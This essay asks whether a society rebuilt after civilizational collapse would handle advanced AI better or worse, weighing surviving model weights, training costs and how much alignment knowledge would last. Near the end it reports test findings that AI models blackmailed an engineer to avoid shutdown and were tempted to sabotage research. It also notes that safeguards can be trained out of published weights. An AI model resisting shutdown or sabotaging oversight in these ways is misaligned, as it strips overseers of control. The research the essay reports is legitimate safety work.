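# Whether a civilization rebuilt after collapse would handle advanced AI better or worse

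## What would it mean to develop advanced AI a second time?

A nuclear war or an engineered pandemic might kill most people and bring down power grids, trade and governments over most of the world, but still leave millions alive. If the survivors' descendants rebuilt industrial civilization far enough, they could eventually develop advanced artificial intelligence again. A small number of philosophers and researchers have argued since about 2013 over whether they would handle it better or worse than people are handling it now.

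Collapse here means the loss of industrial society over most of the world, with survivors who can in time rebuild. Definitions vary slightly. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Civilizational collapse* defines it as a drastic fall in population or social complexity across essentially the whole world for an extended period. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) sets no threshold but distinguishes how long a collapse lasts from whether it is permanent. A collapse can last for centuries and still be recoverable, so a failure to recover by some date does not show that recovery is impossible.

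If recovery is impossible, the collapse is an existential catastrophe, the term for human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of what humanity could have become. Sienicki and Sienicki add another kind, in which people survive, and perhaps prosper, but permanently lose any real influence over where civilization goes. A recoverable collapse is not an existential catastrophe, however many people it kills, though it may lead to one later.

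Advanced AI could bring about any of these. The main worry is that developers will build superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people in nearly every kind of thinking, but fail at alignment, the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. Here, the "first run" means the present development of advanced AI, and the "second run" means its development by a rebuilt civilization. The probability that the first run ends in existential catastrophe is p1, and the probability that the second does is p2.

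How AI is made matters a good deal for what a collapse would destroy. A modern AI model is a network of simple processing units, and each connection between them has a numerical strength called a weight. In training, developers feed the network enormous amounts of data, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the output is wrong. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the first stage of training alone takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and a leading system built from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Training produces a file, and anyone with that file, suitable chips and the right software can run the model. Running it, which engineers call inference, takes far less computation than training, though newer "reasoning" models use more than older ones. Some developers publish their weights for download, and nobody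 can recall them afterwards.

The weights of a trained model are the most expensive product of AI research and also among the easiest to copy. Alignment is harder to copy. Part of it is in the weights, because developers train models further on human judgements of their answers, but much of the understanding behind it is in papers and in what a few researchers know.

### How the question arose

People who write about the very long-term future often describe the present as a time of perils, when a civilization can destroy itself but has not yet made itself secure. In the simplest version of this picture, humanity goes through this period once and either perishes or comes out safe. A collapse with survivors would then be horrifying for those who lived through it but matter little in the long run, because the survivors would catch up. William MacAskill, a philosopher and leading advocate of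 this long-term view, estimates that even if a catastrophe killed 99.9 percent of people and left 8 million, the chance of eventually regaining today's technology would be well over 95 percent.

That estimate is usually a comfort. But today's technology includes AI, so anyone who accepts the estimate should also expect a second run.

Brian Tomasik's *How Would Catastrophic Risks Affect Prospects for Compromise?* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2013) was an early discussion of how a disaster would affect the development of AI. International conflict had driven nuclear weapons programmes from the Manhattan Project to Pakistan's, and Tomasik thought a catastrophe that made war more likely might similarly set off a reckless race to build human-level AI. A deeper setback would be a "roll of the dice" on how society develops. Tomasik tentatively thought the result might well be worse overall, since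 the present is peaceful and democratic by historical standards.

Two years later Nick Beckstead, then at the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, questioned the assumption that survivors would catch up. In GiveWell's *The long-term significance of reducing global catastrophic risks*, Beckstead judged recovery significantly more likely than not, but not assured. Historians disagree about why the Industrial Revolution happened, and there is no real precedent for recovery from such a collapse. The Black Death killed between 17 and 45 percent of the world's people, but before rapid progress had begun, while the 1918 influenza and the two world wars each killed about 5 percent at most. Beckstead compared the situation to tending a sapling without knowing how trees work. After cutting off 40 percent of its branches, one could hardly be confident that it would grow into a redwood.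 The essay also contains an early and direct statement of the worry about p2. Beckstead thought a misaligned superintelligence was significantly more likely if less capable and thoughtful scientists built it, in a violence-prone world, under an authoritarian regime.

*Civilization Re-Emerging After a Catastrophic Collapse* (MichaelA, 2020) summarises a 2019 talk in which the philosopher Karim Jebari gave a reason to doubt recovery. Farming arose independently in many places but industry in only one, even though China and Bengal had most of the usual ingredients, so industry may have been the result of luck. MichaelA replies that industry perhaps spread too fast for anyone else to invent it separately. In the discussion under the post, David Manheim makes what seems the better reply, that earlier societies didn't know such progress was possible, while survivors would know unless nearly all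 knowledge was lost. Jebari's evidence is about inventing industry from nothing, but survivors would be copying it. They would still need the fuel, people and peace to do so, and MacAskill's 95 percent is a judgement rather than the output of a model. Any claim about p2 assumes that recovery succeeds, because otherwise there is no second run.

In December 2025 MacAskill returned to the subject and defined two terms. A catastrophic setback is a catastrophe that sets civilization's technology back by at least 100 years, and Sisyphus risk is the extra existential risk from having to go through the time of perils again. MacAskill guesses that the risk is higher the second time (p2) than the first (p1), because present society is on track to handle AI unusually well, though by a low standard, and a second attempt would probably be more typical.

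MacAskill describes this post as a draft, written in about a day with AI doing as much of the work as possible, and published to attract comments. It is rough in places. For example, one reader noticed that the post sometimes ends the first run at the arrival of human-level AI and sometimes at the much later point of lasting security. MacAskill agreed, and added that concepts often drift when he writes with AI, which he finds annoying. The post's terms are useful, though its numbers are only illustrative, and some of the best thinking on the question is in the comments.

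Most recently, OscarD argued in *Would democracy and good values recover after civilisational collapse?* (2026) that Beckstead and MacAskill were too quick to expect a rebuilt society to have worse values and less democracy. OscarD thinks democracy is quite likely to survive or return, but mainly argues for more uncertainty.

### What the collapse interrupts

These writers do not all have the same collapse in mind, and some of their disagreement comes from that.

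Tomasik and Beckstead were writing before there was any very capable AI. A collapse at that stage would leave libraries, general science and the idea of a thinking machine, but no model worth running and almost no practical experience of making one safe. The forum question *Longtermist Consequences of a New Dark Age?* describes such a case, in which engineered germs bring down civilization and set AI back by many decades. Has the disaster narrowly averted an AI catastrophe, or only delayed it by a century or so? If recovery is likely, "delayed" is closer to the truth, and different people will face the problem with different resources.

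A collapse now would leave much more behind. Copies of published model weights are on many drives, the chips to run them are in data centres and offices, and the methods for training new models are in print. Survivors would also inherit partial alignment techniques and a record of models misbehaving. In OscarD's motivating scenario, which falls late in this stage, a country that is losing the race to superintelligence starts a war out of fear. The war turns nuclear, and world population falls below one billion in the nuclear winter that follows.

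In MacAskill's case, which comes later still, war or disease destroys a society that has already built and aligned a superintelligence. In principle this leaves the most to inherit, since there would be a working method of alignment and perhaps copies of the aligned systems. MacAskill expects most of this to be lost unless people make special efforts beforehand to preserve it. One commenter thought most of it would probably survive, because some superintelligent systems might keep running for the first couple of decades and could advise survivors on how to preserve the weights. Commenters also questioned the hundred-year threshold. One argued that what matters is whether society falls back to a state in which it no longer has any aligned superintelligence, rather than how many years it loses.

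How a second run affects the total danger from AI also depends on when collapse happens. If it happens before superintelligence, the second run replaces the first. The danger from AI would then fall if p2 were lower than p1, leaving aside the chance that nobody recovers, though the collapse itself would cause immense suffering. If collapse happens after aligned superintelligence, humanity has already survived the first run, so even a very careful second run adds danger.

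### How long recovery takes

MacAskill's hundred years measures how much technology is lost, not how long it takes to recover. A society reduced to 1920s technology might regain the rest in forty years with manuals and surviving engineers, or need four hundred without them. Guesses about recovery time go as high as the economist Robin Hanson's twenty thousand years. For AI, it is enough to distinguish recoveries that take a few decades, one to three centuries, or millennia, because different things would survive each length of time.

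A few decades after a collapse, many eyewitnesses are still alive, including people who trained or studied AI models and could teach others. Library books are still in good condition. Some computers work, although solid-state drives may begin to lose data after a few years without power, and hard disks last longer only until their moving parts fail. The essay *On Collapse Risk (C-Risk)* calls the return of a substantial core of modern technology within one human generation a "Bounce". It is hard to say whether such a quick recovery is realistic. In *Projections of Earth's Technosphere*, Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis (2026) simulated civilizations that collapse and recover over a thousand years. In the scenarios where collapse can happen, growth stops for 20 to 100 years, mostly 40 or more. They chose those values to fit their scenarios, without observations to base them on. The values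 cover only the pause before growth resumes, and regaining the lost ground would take longer.

If recovery took one to three centuries, no eyewitnesses would be left by the end, though early in that span some people would have heard the story from a grandparent. Acid-free paper and microfilm can last for centuries in decent conditions, so much of the printed record could remain. Computers that nobody maintained would stop working as their capacitors dried out and solder joints cracked. Digital files, including AI model weights, would survive only where people kept copying them to new devices, which requires someone to keep making devices. Vaguer memories would last better. Baum, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization*, expect the first generations after a catastrophe to have strong cultural memories of farming and what it can do, and something similar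 is presumably true of industry. OscarD thinks attachment to democracy could last for tens to hundreds of years in places like Australia and New Zealand, but perhaps not for thousands.

A recovery that takes millennia would most plausibly follow a collapse in which survivors lost farming as well as industry, one of the paths that Baum and colleagues describe. By then, no unmaintained machine would work, and ordinary books would have rotted, so their texts would survive only if each generation had recopied them. Etched metal and ruins would remain, and perhaps some archival film, the best of which is designed to last 500 to 1,000 years. Manheim points out that people could learn from the remains alone that billions once lived with flying machines and instant communication. They would learn much less about AI, since a ruined data centre is a large shed full of corroded metal. Matt Putz, commenting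 on MacAskill's draft, expects a rebuilt society to learn very early that its predecessor had reached something like human-level AI. That seems right for recoveries within one to three centuries, but doubtful for those that take millennia.

### Better, worse and sooner

Whether a rebuilt civilization would do "better or worse" depends both on whether p2 is lower or higher than p1 and on how good the future would be if the second run succeeded. MacAskill and Guive Assadi argue in *Beyond Existential Risk* that people can change the long-term future a great deal without changing the chance of existential catastrophe, and that we could ignore such changes only if likely futures were all either extremely good or close to worthless.

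A lower risk of existential catastrophe doesn't guarantee a better future. After a collapse, a cautious, illiberal world government might spend fifty years on alignment, get it right, and then use superintelligence to keep its own customs in force indefinitely. Its p2 might be well below p1, yet the future might still be much worse than one a free society would have made. (If the regime were bad enough, its permanence would be an existential catastrophe and would count towards p2.) Putz suspects that collapse would affect the quality of the future more than it would affect the risk of catastrophe. MacAskill thinks the effect on quality is at least as large under many plausible assumptions, but is unsure whether the future would be better or worse.

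Surviving models could well shorten the time a rebuilt society needs to develop advanced AI again, but getting there sooner would not necessarily be more dangerous. A society that got there sixty years after the collapse, with its alignment textbooks intact and no rival to race against, could easily be safer than one that took four centuries and was poor and at war. A short interval since the collapse may be harmless in itself. The danger is greater if AI comes early relative to the society's other development, so that people can run a powerful model before they have the laboratories, laws or specialists to examine it.

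It is also unclear how much extra time would help. In the GiveWell essay, Beckstead gave little weight to the idea that a catastrophe might buy time to prepare, because preparing for a technology decades ahead is very hard and gets easier as the technology approaches. To Beckstead, the character of the people and institutions in charge seemed more important. Sören Mindermann objected in the comments that time can improve people and institutions too. It can, but as Beckstead replied, a catastrophe may delay social progress as much as technical progress, in which case people and institutions would be no wiser when the technology arrived.

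Sometimes AI development becomes both faster and more dangerous because of a shared cause. In the war scenario that worried Tomasik, governments' fear of each other makes them hurry, take risks and refuse to cooperate. Slowing development a little would not reduce that fear.

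## Would surviving AI models bring advanced AI sooner?

Survivors would need less time to rebuild advanced AI if they inherited working chips, trained weights, the code for running and training models, published methods, or just the knowledge that such AI is possible and roughly how people made it. The things that would save the most work would generally be lost first.

A society with working AI chips would not need to rebuild the industry that makes them, which would probably be one of the last parts of an industrial economy to return. If it had a model's weights, it would not need to train that model. The weights are useless without a program that combines the numbers in the right order, but for a standard design that program might be a thousand lines long, and a good programmer could rewrite it from a published description. A society with only published methods would still have to train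 a model, but the methods would greatly reduce the resources required.

Survivors could be sure that much larger neural networks work much better. That knowledge would not lower any costs, but they would know what to spend money on. Researchers were already building neural networks in the 1950s, yet for most of the next half-century the field's money and talent went elsewhere, partly because nobody could be sure that much larger ones would work much better.

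### What a file of weights would save

The computation saved by having a model's weights is easy to estimate. Let N be the number of weights and D the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in the training data. Running the model takes about 2N operations per token, because each weight takes part in about one multiplication and one addition. Training takes about three times as many, because it also involves working backwards through the network to calculate how each weight should change. Training on D tokens therefore takes about 6ND operations, as much as generating 3D tokens with the finished model. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) uses the same formula to estimate the training computation of 809 models.

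Anyone who found a trained model's file and a suitable chip could use the model without repeating the computation that trained it. Training a model with 70 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 operations. A good AI chip of the early 2020s can sustain about 4 × 10^14 operations a second, so a single chip would need about 500 years. The same chip could run the finished model immediately if engineers had compressed each weight to a byte or less so that the file fit in the chip's memory. It could theoretically produce almost 3,000 tokens a second, but real speeds are lower because the chip spends much of its time fetching weights.

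Many large models are now "mixtures of experts", which contain many specialised parts and use only a few of them for each token. For these models, the N in the formula is the number of active weights, not the total. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes one such family, made by the Chinese company DeepSeek. The larger model, V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion weights, of which 49 billion are active, and DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens. That comes to 9.7 × 10^24 operations, or about 770 years on the same single chip. The smaller model, V4-Flash, has 284 billion weights, of which 13 billion are active, and its 32 trillion tokens of training come to about 200 years. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the largest training runs have probably passed 10^26 operations, a number that would take one chip about 8,000 years.

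Running a mixture of experts takes little arithmetic but a lot of memory, because every expert must be available in case it is used for the next token. At about four bits per weight, V4-Flash takes up 145 GiB (156 gigabytes), according to *Multi-GPU MoE Inference with Adaptive Expert Offloading* (2026). By the same ratio, V4-Pro would take up nearly 900 gigabytes, which would fill about a dozen 80-gigabyte chips. People with fewer chips could keep most of the experts in ordinary computer memory and fetch them as needed, but the model would run more slowly.

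The formula also underestimates what a surviving file is worth, because it covers only the final training run. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that final runs took about 10 percent of the computation OpenAI used for research and development in 2024. Experiments took the rest, and the ratios for Chinese companies seem to be similar. If DeepSeek's ratio is the same, a copy of V4-Pro contains the results of roughly 7,700 chip-years of computation.

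Inherited weights matter most to people who have only a few working chips and no prospect of making more. They would save less time for a society with many chips, because a thousand salvaged chips could in principle repeat V4-Pro's final training run in about nine months, if survivors could connect and power them.

Surviving weights alone would return survivors only to roughly the level of AI reached before the collapse. Going further would require more training, but they could start from the old weights. Training V4-Pro on another trillion tokens would take about 23 chip-years, compared with about 770 to train it from scratch.

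The model could also help with AI research, and each improved model might speed up work on the next. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that, with people and computing power held fixed, progress would accelerate by itself if every one-point rise on a standard index of AI capability made research at least 15 percent more productive. Interpreting recent evidence generously, they put the current figure at about 9 percent, though they think it is rising. On those estimates, a salvaged server and a good model would give survivors a very useful assistant but would not set off runaway progress.

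### What kept methods would be worth

If the chips and weights are gone, a rebuilt society has to train its own models, but it inherits knowledge of how to do so with less computation. Researchers measure this algorithmic progress by how much less computation a newer method needs to match an older one's performance. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Anson Ho and colleagues, estimates that the computation needed falls about threefold a year. At that rate, a job that needed 59,000 chips would need only one a decade later, since 3^10 is about 59,000. A society that had kept the methods would get the whole gain without doing the research.

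The total is extremely sensitive to the annual rate. Over ten years, a twofold annual rate compounds to about a thousandfold, and a tenfold rate to ten-billionfold. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates from threefold to sixtyfold a year, and warns that if the trend continues, a single consumer chip might eventually be enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Ho's best guess is tenfold a year, with an 80 percent interval from twofold to fiftyfold.

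Ho finds such figures suspicious. If efficiency improved tenfold a year, the language model DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which was released almost six years earlier, yet their designs are not that different.

One possible explanation is that the gains depend on scale. Ho's 2024 paper considered this and judged the effect negligible. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested it in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) by training small models with and without the main innovations from 2012 to 2023. Even with a generous allowance for untested innovations, they could account for less than a 100-fold gain in efficiency at small scale, while the earlier estimate implied a 22,000-fold gain. They then compared the transformer, the design behind most current language models, with an older design called the LSTM, and found that the transformer's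 advantage grew as training runs got bigger. Projecting this to 2023 training budgets gave a total gain of 3,360-fold, most of it from the transformer and a better rule for balancing model size against data. Sanderson and colleagues had reached a similar view in *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), which examined advances case by case and found that the most valuable ones tended to need a lot of computation.

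Cunningham and colleagues put the Gundlach results at 1.5-fold a year for small training runs and 2.5-fold for the largest, which compound over a decade to 58-fold and about 9,500-fold. They also give a formula for the extreme case, in which capability is C = min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the methods and T is the computation available for training. Imagine two societies with T = 10, one with methods of quality 10 and the other with inherited methods of quality 1,000. Both get C = 100, so the inherited methods give no advantage. If both later reach T = 1,000, the first gets 10,000 and the second gets a million. A real recovery could follow a less extreme version of this pattern, with inherited methods making little difference for a long time and then a great deal once chips were plentiful.

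A shortage of computing would limit the benefit of these methods for societies that had lost modern chips altogether and were working their way up through primitive ones of their own. Gundlach and colleagues use a 2023 budget of 1.3 × 10^22 operations, which a single modern chip could perform in about a year. Survivors with a salvaged server room would therefore already have enough computing to benefit from the methods.

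I would not rely too heavily on any of these figures, and neither does Ho, who points out that the Gundlach team ran experiments only up to 10^18 operations but made some projections as far as 10^23.

Cunningham and colleagues add that developers may have found methods suited to huge training runs because they had huge amounts of computing power. People who were short of it for generations might develop methods better suited to small runs, which developers before the collapse had little reason to look for.

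Evidence from released models is more encouraging for a poor society with modest ambitions. The best models in Mertens and colleagues' data owe 80 to 90 percent of their performance to the amount of computation used. But the computation needed to reach a fixed, low score on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning fell 50-fold among major developers in about two years, and nearly 8,000-fold with small developers included. Survivors who wanted a decent model rather than the best one would gain a lot from methods like the ones behind these reductions.

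A rebuilt society might not inherit all of these methods. Mertens and colleagues find that techniques particular to individual companies contributed about as much to the savings in computation as advances the whole field shared, and company techniques are mostly in private code and employees' memories. Some savings also come from distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, called the teacher. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of its teacher's capabilities with 3 percent of the computation. Because distillation requires a teacher, the methods would be more useful to a society that had also kept some model weights.

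Data may matter as much as either. Beren Millidge argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that much of the apparent improvement came from better training text, including huge amounts of synthetic mathematics and code aimed at the tests. In September 2026 Patel and Han tried to separate the two effects in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They trained small models on every combination of representative recipes and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the computation needed 12-fold, and better recipes cut it 3.7-fold. Patel and Han suspect that selecting data carefully matters less for large models, which have spare capacity for low-quality text.

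Their combined rate of improvement, 1.57-fold a year, compounds to about 90-fold in a decade, not far from the 58-fold that the Gundlach results imply for small runs. Ten years of inherited progress would therefore probably give a society with very little computing a gain of less than 100-fold, which is still large but far below 59,000-fold.

Training data is also bulky. At about four characters per token, V4-Pro's 33 trillion tokens would fill about 130 terabytes, roughly 150 times as much space as the weights. Presumably far fewer people keep copies of the data. A society that had lost it could scan the books in its surviving libraries or use an old model to write training material.

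A good textbook would help survivors even with methods that bring no immediate gain, because they would know which unpromising results to ignore. A small laboratory comparing a transformer with an LSTM might see only a modest difference and abandon the transformer. Ho makes a similar point about training models to reason at length, which would plausibly have been a waste of time with a model as small as GPT-2.

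### Which models people might find

Models with published weights are the most likely to survive, and these are now very capable. DeepSeek judges that V4-Pro's reasoning was three to six months behind that of the best closed models when it was released. In the company's own tests of multi-step work with tools, V4-Pro beat Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and came close to Opus 4.5. V4-Flash is easier to carry and reasons about as well as V4-Pro when given longer to work, but it does worse on tests of factual knowledge, which is a drawback for people who have lost their libraries.

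Anyone who wants to run these models on their own machines downloads a copy. *Multi-GPU MoE Inference with Adaptive Expert Offloading* used downloaded copies of three. The largest, GLM-5.2, takes up 414 GiB and would fit on an ordinary external drive. Companies, universities and hobbyists in many countries also have copies. There is no reliable count, but the models' survival depends more on how widely the copies are spread than on the quality of any one drive.

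Developers guard the weights of the strongest closed models, so there are far fewer copies of them. Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of its models. *Model weight preservation*, by the philosopher Bradford Saad, reviews the reasons for this, including the models' possible welfare, the risk that models will misbehave to avoid being shut down, and a wish to avoid closing off options irreversibly. Surviving the collapse of civilization is not on the list. Saad takes the promise to mean keeping the weights on some piece of hardware, which is cheap. Estimates that Saad got from three AI models were all under $100 a year per copy. The promise is a good precedent, but it would be no help if the company no longer existed, and encrypted weights can't be used without the key.

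Preserving AI models is also risky. Saad quotes Olle Häggström's objection that if a developer discovered that a model had extremely dangerous abilities, such as making biological weapons, keeping its weights would risk theft or escape. Saad finds this fairly compelling. After a collapse the worry would be greater, because most of the people who knew which files were dangerous, and why, would be dead.

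### Would the weights last?

MacAskill thinks there is only a very small chance that a later civilization could turn an old system back on without reinventing much of the computer industry. Failing drives are one reason, but even a readable file needs a working chip with the right drivers, operating system, compilers and software libraries. Some high-end systems won't run until they contact a licence server, which would no longer exist. Once the last chips failed, making new ones would take extremely pure materials, machines that print features a few nanometres across, and suppliers on several continents.

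One commenter on MacAskill's draft thought models were more likely to survive, because copying a few gigabytes costs almost nothing and data can outlast any device, much as genes outlast bodies. Suppose each copy needs renewing once a decade and its owner does this half the time. A single copy has about one chance in a thousand of lasting a century, but out of 10,000 copies about ten would last. This assumes that owners succeed or fail independently, though a collapse could stop them all at once, and the commenter accepts that much depends on how long society is unable to make new drives.

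Surviving AI models might help people preserve them. One commenter imagined superintelligent advisers, which could help people move the weights to hard drives and then to something more durable, and work out the least equipment needed to keep a few systems running indefinitely. Today's open models are far from superintelligent, but a model doesn't need to be to explain how to look after a hard drive. It would be harder to find spare parts and to persuade hungry people to use electricity for a server. Much would also depend on the disaster. A pandemic leaves machines intact, as another commenter noted, whereas a nuclear war would destroy many of them.

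Another reply, which doesn't depend on weights, is that the most important insights about AI algorithms could fit into a small book, if readers were prepared to do a lot of tedious work to implement them. People could read the book without a computer, whereas printing weights would be impractical because V4-Flash alone would fill about 100 million pages in ordinary type.

The main ideas behind advanced AI do seem to fit in a small book, but its readers would have more than routine work left to do. Mertens and colleagues found that a single company can train two models that differ more than 40-fold in efficiency, so experts with the same knowledge can still get very different results.

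If recovery took a few decades, some copies of open weights would probably still be readable, because so many existed before the collapse. If it took one to three centuries, any region that had kept making drives and computers would not have fallen very far, and its neighbours might get both the weights and the machines from it. If no such region existed, people would inherit only what had been stored on paper and film.

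### Reasons to go looking

Putz thinks MacAskill underrates how hard people would try to recover the old knowledge. Historians would be fascinated by a more advanced civilization that had collapsed, and recovering its knowledge would also be very profitable. Many of today's richest people foresaw the importance of some technology, such as online commerce, software or AI, and scientists gain a similar advantage from knowing which fields are promising at a given time. The old civilization's records would contain many insights of this kind. Putz therefore expects large investments in recovery, including attempts to decipher old hard drives, especially once the new civilization neared advanced AI.

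The incentive to recover data would be strongest when the drives were in their worst condition. Two centuries after the collapse, a society might have excellent laboratories and good reason to use them, but no readable drives. Money couldn't restore data that had physically gone, but it could pay for a thorough search of libraries and archives. Since the methods take up so little space, one good find might be enough.

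Putz also expects the knowledge to change the pace of AI and economic development. Investors would know that AI is profitable, so they might fund it earlier, and the economy might grow faster because people would waste less effort on dead ends. Putz is unsure whether this would be good. Greater wealth might make people less inclined to fight over shares of it, but AI progress, which Putz already finds scary, might be even faster.

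Before the collapse, chip makers spent decades serving offices and video games before AI researchers found that graphics chips were well suited to neural networks. A rebuilt society could design chips for AI as soon as it could make good ones, with the methods already written down and investors waiting. It would still need mines, power stations and factories, and old papers about transformers would not help it build those faster. Most of the time saved would therefore come late in the recovery, between the first adequate chips and the first powerful models.

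## Would safety knowledge survive as well as the ability to build AI?

A collapse would destroy some knowledge of how to build capable AI and some knowledge of how to align it. The difference between these losses matters more for p2 than the size of either. In his draft, MacAskill considers only how much alignment knowledge would survive, and his worst case is losing almost all of it. One commenter replied that losing all of it while remembering how to build highly capable AI would be even worse.

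As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a society that inherited nothing would need 60 years to build dangerously capable AI and 70 years to learn how to align it. Suppose also that inheriting the knowledge for either task would shorten that task by 40 years.

| Knowledge that survives | Years to dangerous AI | Years to alignment | Years with dangerous AI but no alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
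| Both kinds | 20 | 30 | 10 |
| Neither kind | 60 | 70 | 10 |
| Only how to build AI | 20 | 70 | 50 |
| Only how to align it | 60 | 30 | 0 |

A society that kept everything or lost everything would spend ten years able to build AI that it could not control. If only the knowledge of how to build AI survived, that period would last fifty years. If only alignment knowledge survived, there would be no such period, but this is barely possible in practice. Alignment papers describe how to train and test AI models, so anyone who learned to apply them would also learn a good deal about building AI.

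The table leaves out one important thing, which is that alignment researchers need capable models to experiment on.

### Why safety knowledge might go first

People can use a file of weights without having the skills of the engineers who trained the model, but aligning a new model requires knowing how to do it. Developers' alignment work does shape the weights, but only for that one model, and anyone who has the weights can remove the safeguards with further training.

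MacAskill thinks much of that know-how is tacit. Practitioners learn from experience which training tricks work, how to interpret a model's confusing behaviour, and what failed and why, and they pass this on mostly by working with others. Small-scale farming should survive a collapse because so many people can do it, but few people have this know-how. If only fifty people have a skill, and each has a 1 percent chance of surviving, there is about a 60 percent chance that none of them will. Any survivors would probably be far apart and busy finding food.

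Written alignment research is fragile too. Most of it is online papers, forum posts and code, which hardly anyone prints, whereas libraries around the world have general textbooks on machine learning.

However, few people can build the most capable models, and some of their best methods are also in private code and employees' memories. If building AI depends on tacit knowledge as much as aligning it does, a collapse might set both back by similar amounts.

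### What bomb designers could not write down

Nuclear weapons are a useful comparison because the basic science has been public for decades and several countries have tried to copy others' work. In a 1995 study, later reprinted in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued that people could in a sense "uninvent" the bomb. If nobody designed or made one for about two generations, the tacit knowledge might disappear, and later designers would have to reinvent the weapon instead of copying it.

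The physicists who built the first atomic bomb badly underestimated how much they would have to learn. In 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, the future director of the Los Alamos laboratory, thought that three experienced people and about as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. The first plan for the laboratory had room for 38 scientists and assistants. Less than three years later, the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000, many of them working on engineering problems that had looked simple.

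The Soviet Union then tried to copy the American design from a detailed description supplied by the spy Klaus Fuchs. Although Stalin gave the work top priority, it took four years, slightly longer than the original project. Britain also tried to copy the American design, and several of its scientists had worked on the American bomb. Mackenzie and Spinardi report in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* that the British attempt also took longer than the original project and produced a significantly different bomb.

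MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired members of nuclear weapons laboratories. Designers had programs of up to a million lines for simulating explosions, but still relied on judgement to decide which results to trust. A newcomer needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to learn the job fully. In the late 1980s, the United States had about fifty good designers. One of them had tried and failed to put all this knowledge into a classified textbook.

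There are reasons to discount some of this. Many of these designers opposed a ban on nuclear testing, so it suited them to stress how much they depended on experience. Every foreign programme in the study that is known to have tested a bomb seems to have succeeded at the first attempt. MacKenzie and Spinardi warn against overstating their case. Designers in later programmes know from earlier ones roughly how hard the task is, related industries can supply some of the tacit skill, and there may be simpler ways to make a crude weapon that works.

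An American experiment in the 1960s also counts against them. Nautilus' *How three students designed an atomic bomb* describes how the Livermore weapons laboratory asked three young physicists with no knowledge of nuclear weapons to design one from unclassified sources, and they succeeded. But nobody built their bomb, so they avoided the engineering problems that had given the Soviet team the most trouble.

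MacKenzie and Spinardi's reservations apply more strongly to building AI than to aligning it. Survivors would know that advanced AI was possible, ordinary programmers would have many of the relevant skills, and a crudely trained model can still be powerful. But a crude alignment method may not be good enough, and its users may not find out in time. People recover tacit skills through trial and error, which works only if they can see the errors. The failure of Livermore's first bomb in 1953 was obvious because the tower that held it was still standing. A badly trained language model also fails visibly, by writing nonsense, but a model with a hidden flaw in its alignment may pass every test that people know how to give it.

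Tacit knowledge is therefore a reason to expect that people would be slow to recover the ability to build AI, and slower to recover the ability to align it. It matters least where trained models survive, because running them takes much less skill than making them. The difference between the loss of AI capability and the loss of alignment ability would also be largest in that case.

### Finding alignment again

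Losing alignment knowledge would matter less if people rediscovered it in time. Another commenter on MacAskill's draft thought this could happen more or less automatically, because many alignment techniques closely resemble the techniques that make AI capable. In reinforcement learning, for example, a model produces many answers, a program scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. This makes the model better at mathematics if the program checks solutions to mathematical problems, and can make it more helpful or careful if the program predicts how much people would approve of each answer. A society that had reinvented the method for one purpose would probably soon try it for the other.

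A rebuilt civilization would find it harder to reinvent the scores used to train an AI's behaviour. Checking a sum is easy, but a program that scores behaviour is only as good as the judgement behind it. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a case at Anthropic in which researchers wanted to select good examples of how an AI should behave when tempted to do something unethical. The company's existing scoring program, used in reinforcement learning, was bad at identifying them, and training on the examples it favoured did little good.

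Anthropic's safety training once consisted almost entirely of conversations, which was adequate while people mainly used its models for chat. When the models began to use software tools and act more independently, the training no longer covered what they did, and Anthropic didn't notice the gap until its Claude 4 models. If a company with a safety staff and complete records can fall behind like this, a rebuilt society might too, even if it rediscovered every important technique. How much that mattered would depend on how dangerous its models were by then.

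The commenter who compared the two kinds of loss also had second thoughts, suggesting that remembering how to build capable AI might be good for safety because people could do more useful alignment research with capable models to study. In the table, a society that knows only how to build AI would do no worse than one that knows nothing if it could fit fifty years of alignment work into ten. This may be possible, because the society that knows nothing would spend most of its seventy years without models to experiment on.

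This argument is strongest if survivors are short of computing power rather than knowledge. Knowing how to build dangerous AI would not let them build it any sooner if they first had to rebuild the chip industry. Meanwhile, they could run old models on a few salvaged chips and study their faults for decades. So keeping the knowledge of how to build AI but losing the safety knowledge is the worst case for a society that can build AI quickly, but it might be better than losing both for a society that can't. Even then, people would have to choose to use scarce chips for safety research rather than for designing engines, diagnosing diseases or planning a war.

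### How good would the inheritance be?

A rebuilt society could not learn how to align superintelligence from even a complete record of today's alignment research, because nobody knows how to do it. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, evhub (2025), an Anthropic researcher, considers most current language models "pretty well aligned" but is still very worried about future ones. Survivors could still inherit methods that work fairly well on models like today's.

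*Teaching Claude Why* is a good example of what such a record might contain. In earlier tests, some AI models placed in fictional dilemmas had blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov and colleagues tried different kinds of extra training on Claude Sonnet 4, then measured how often it misbehaved in scenarios that gave it an incentive to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

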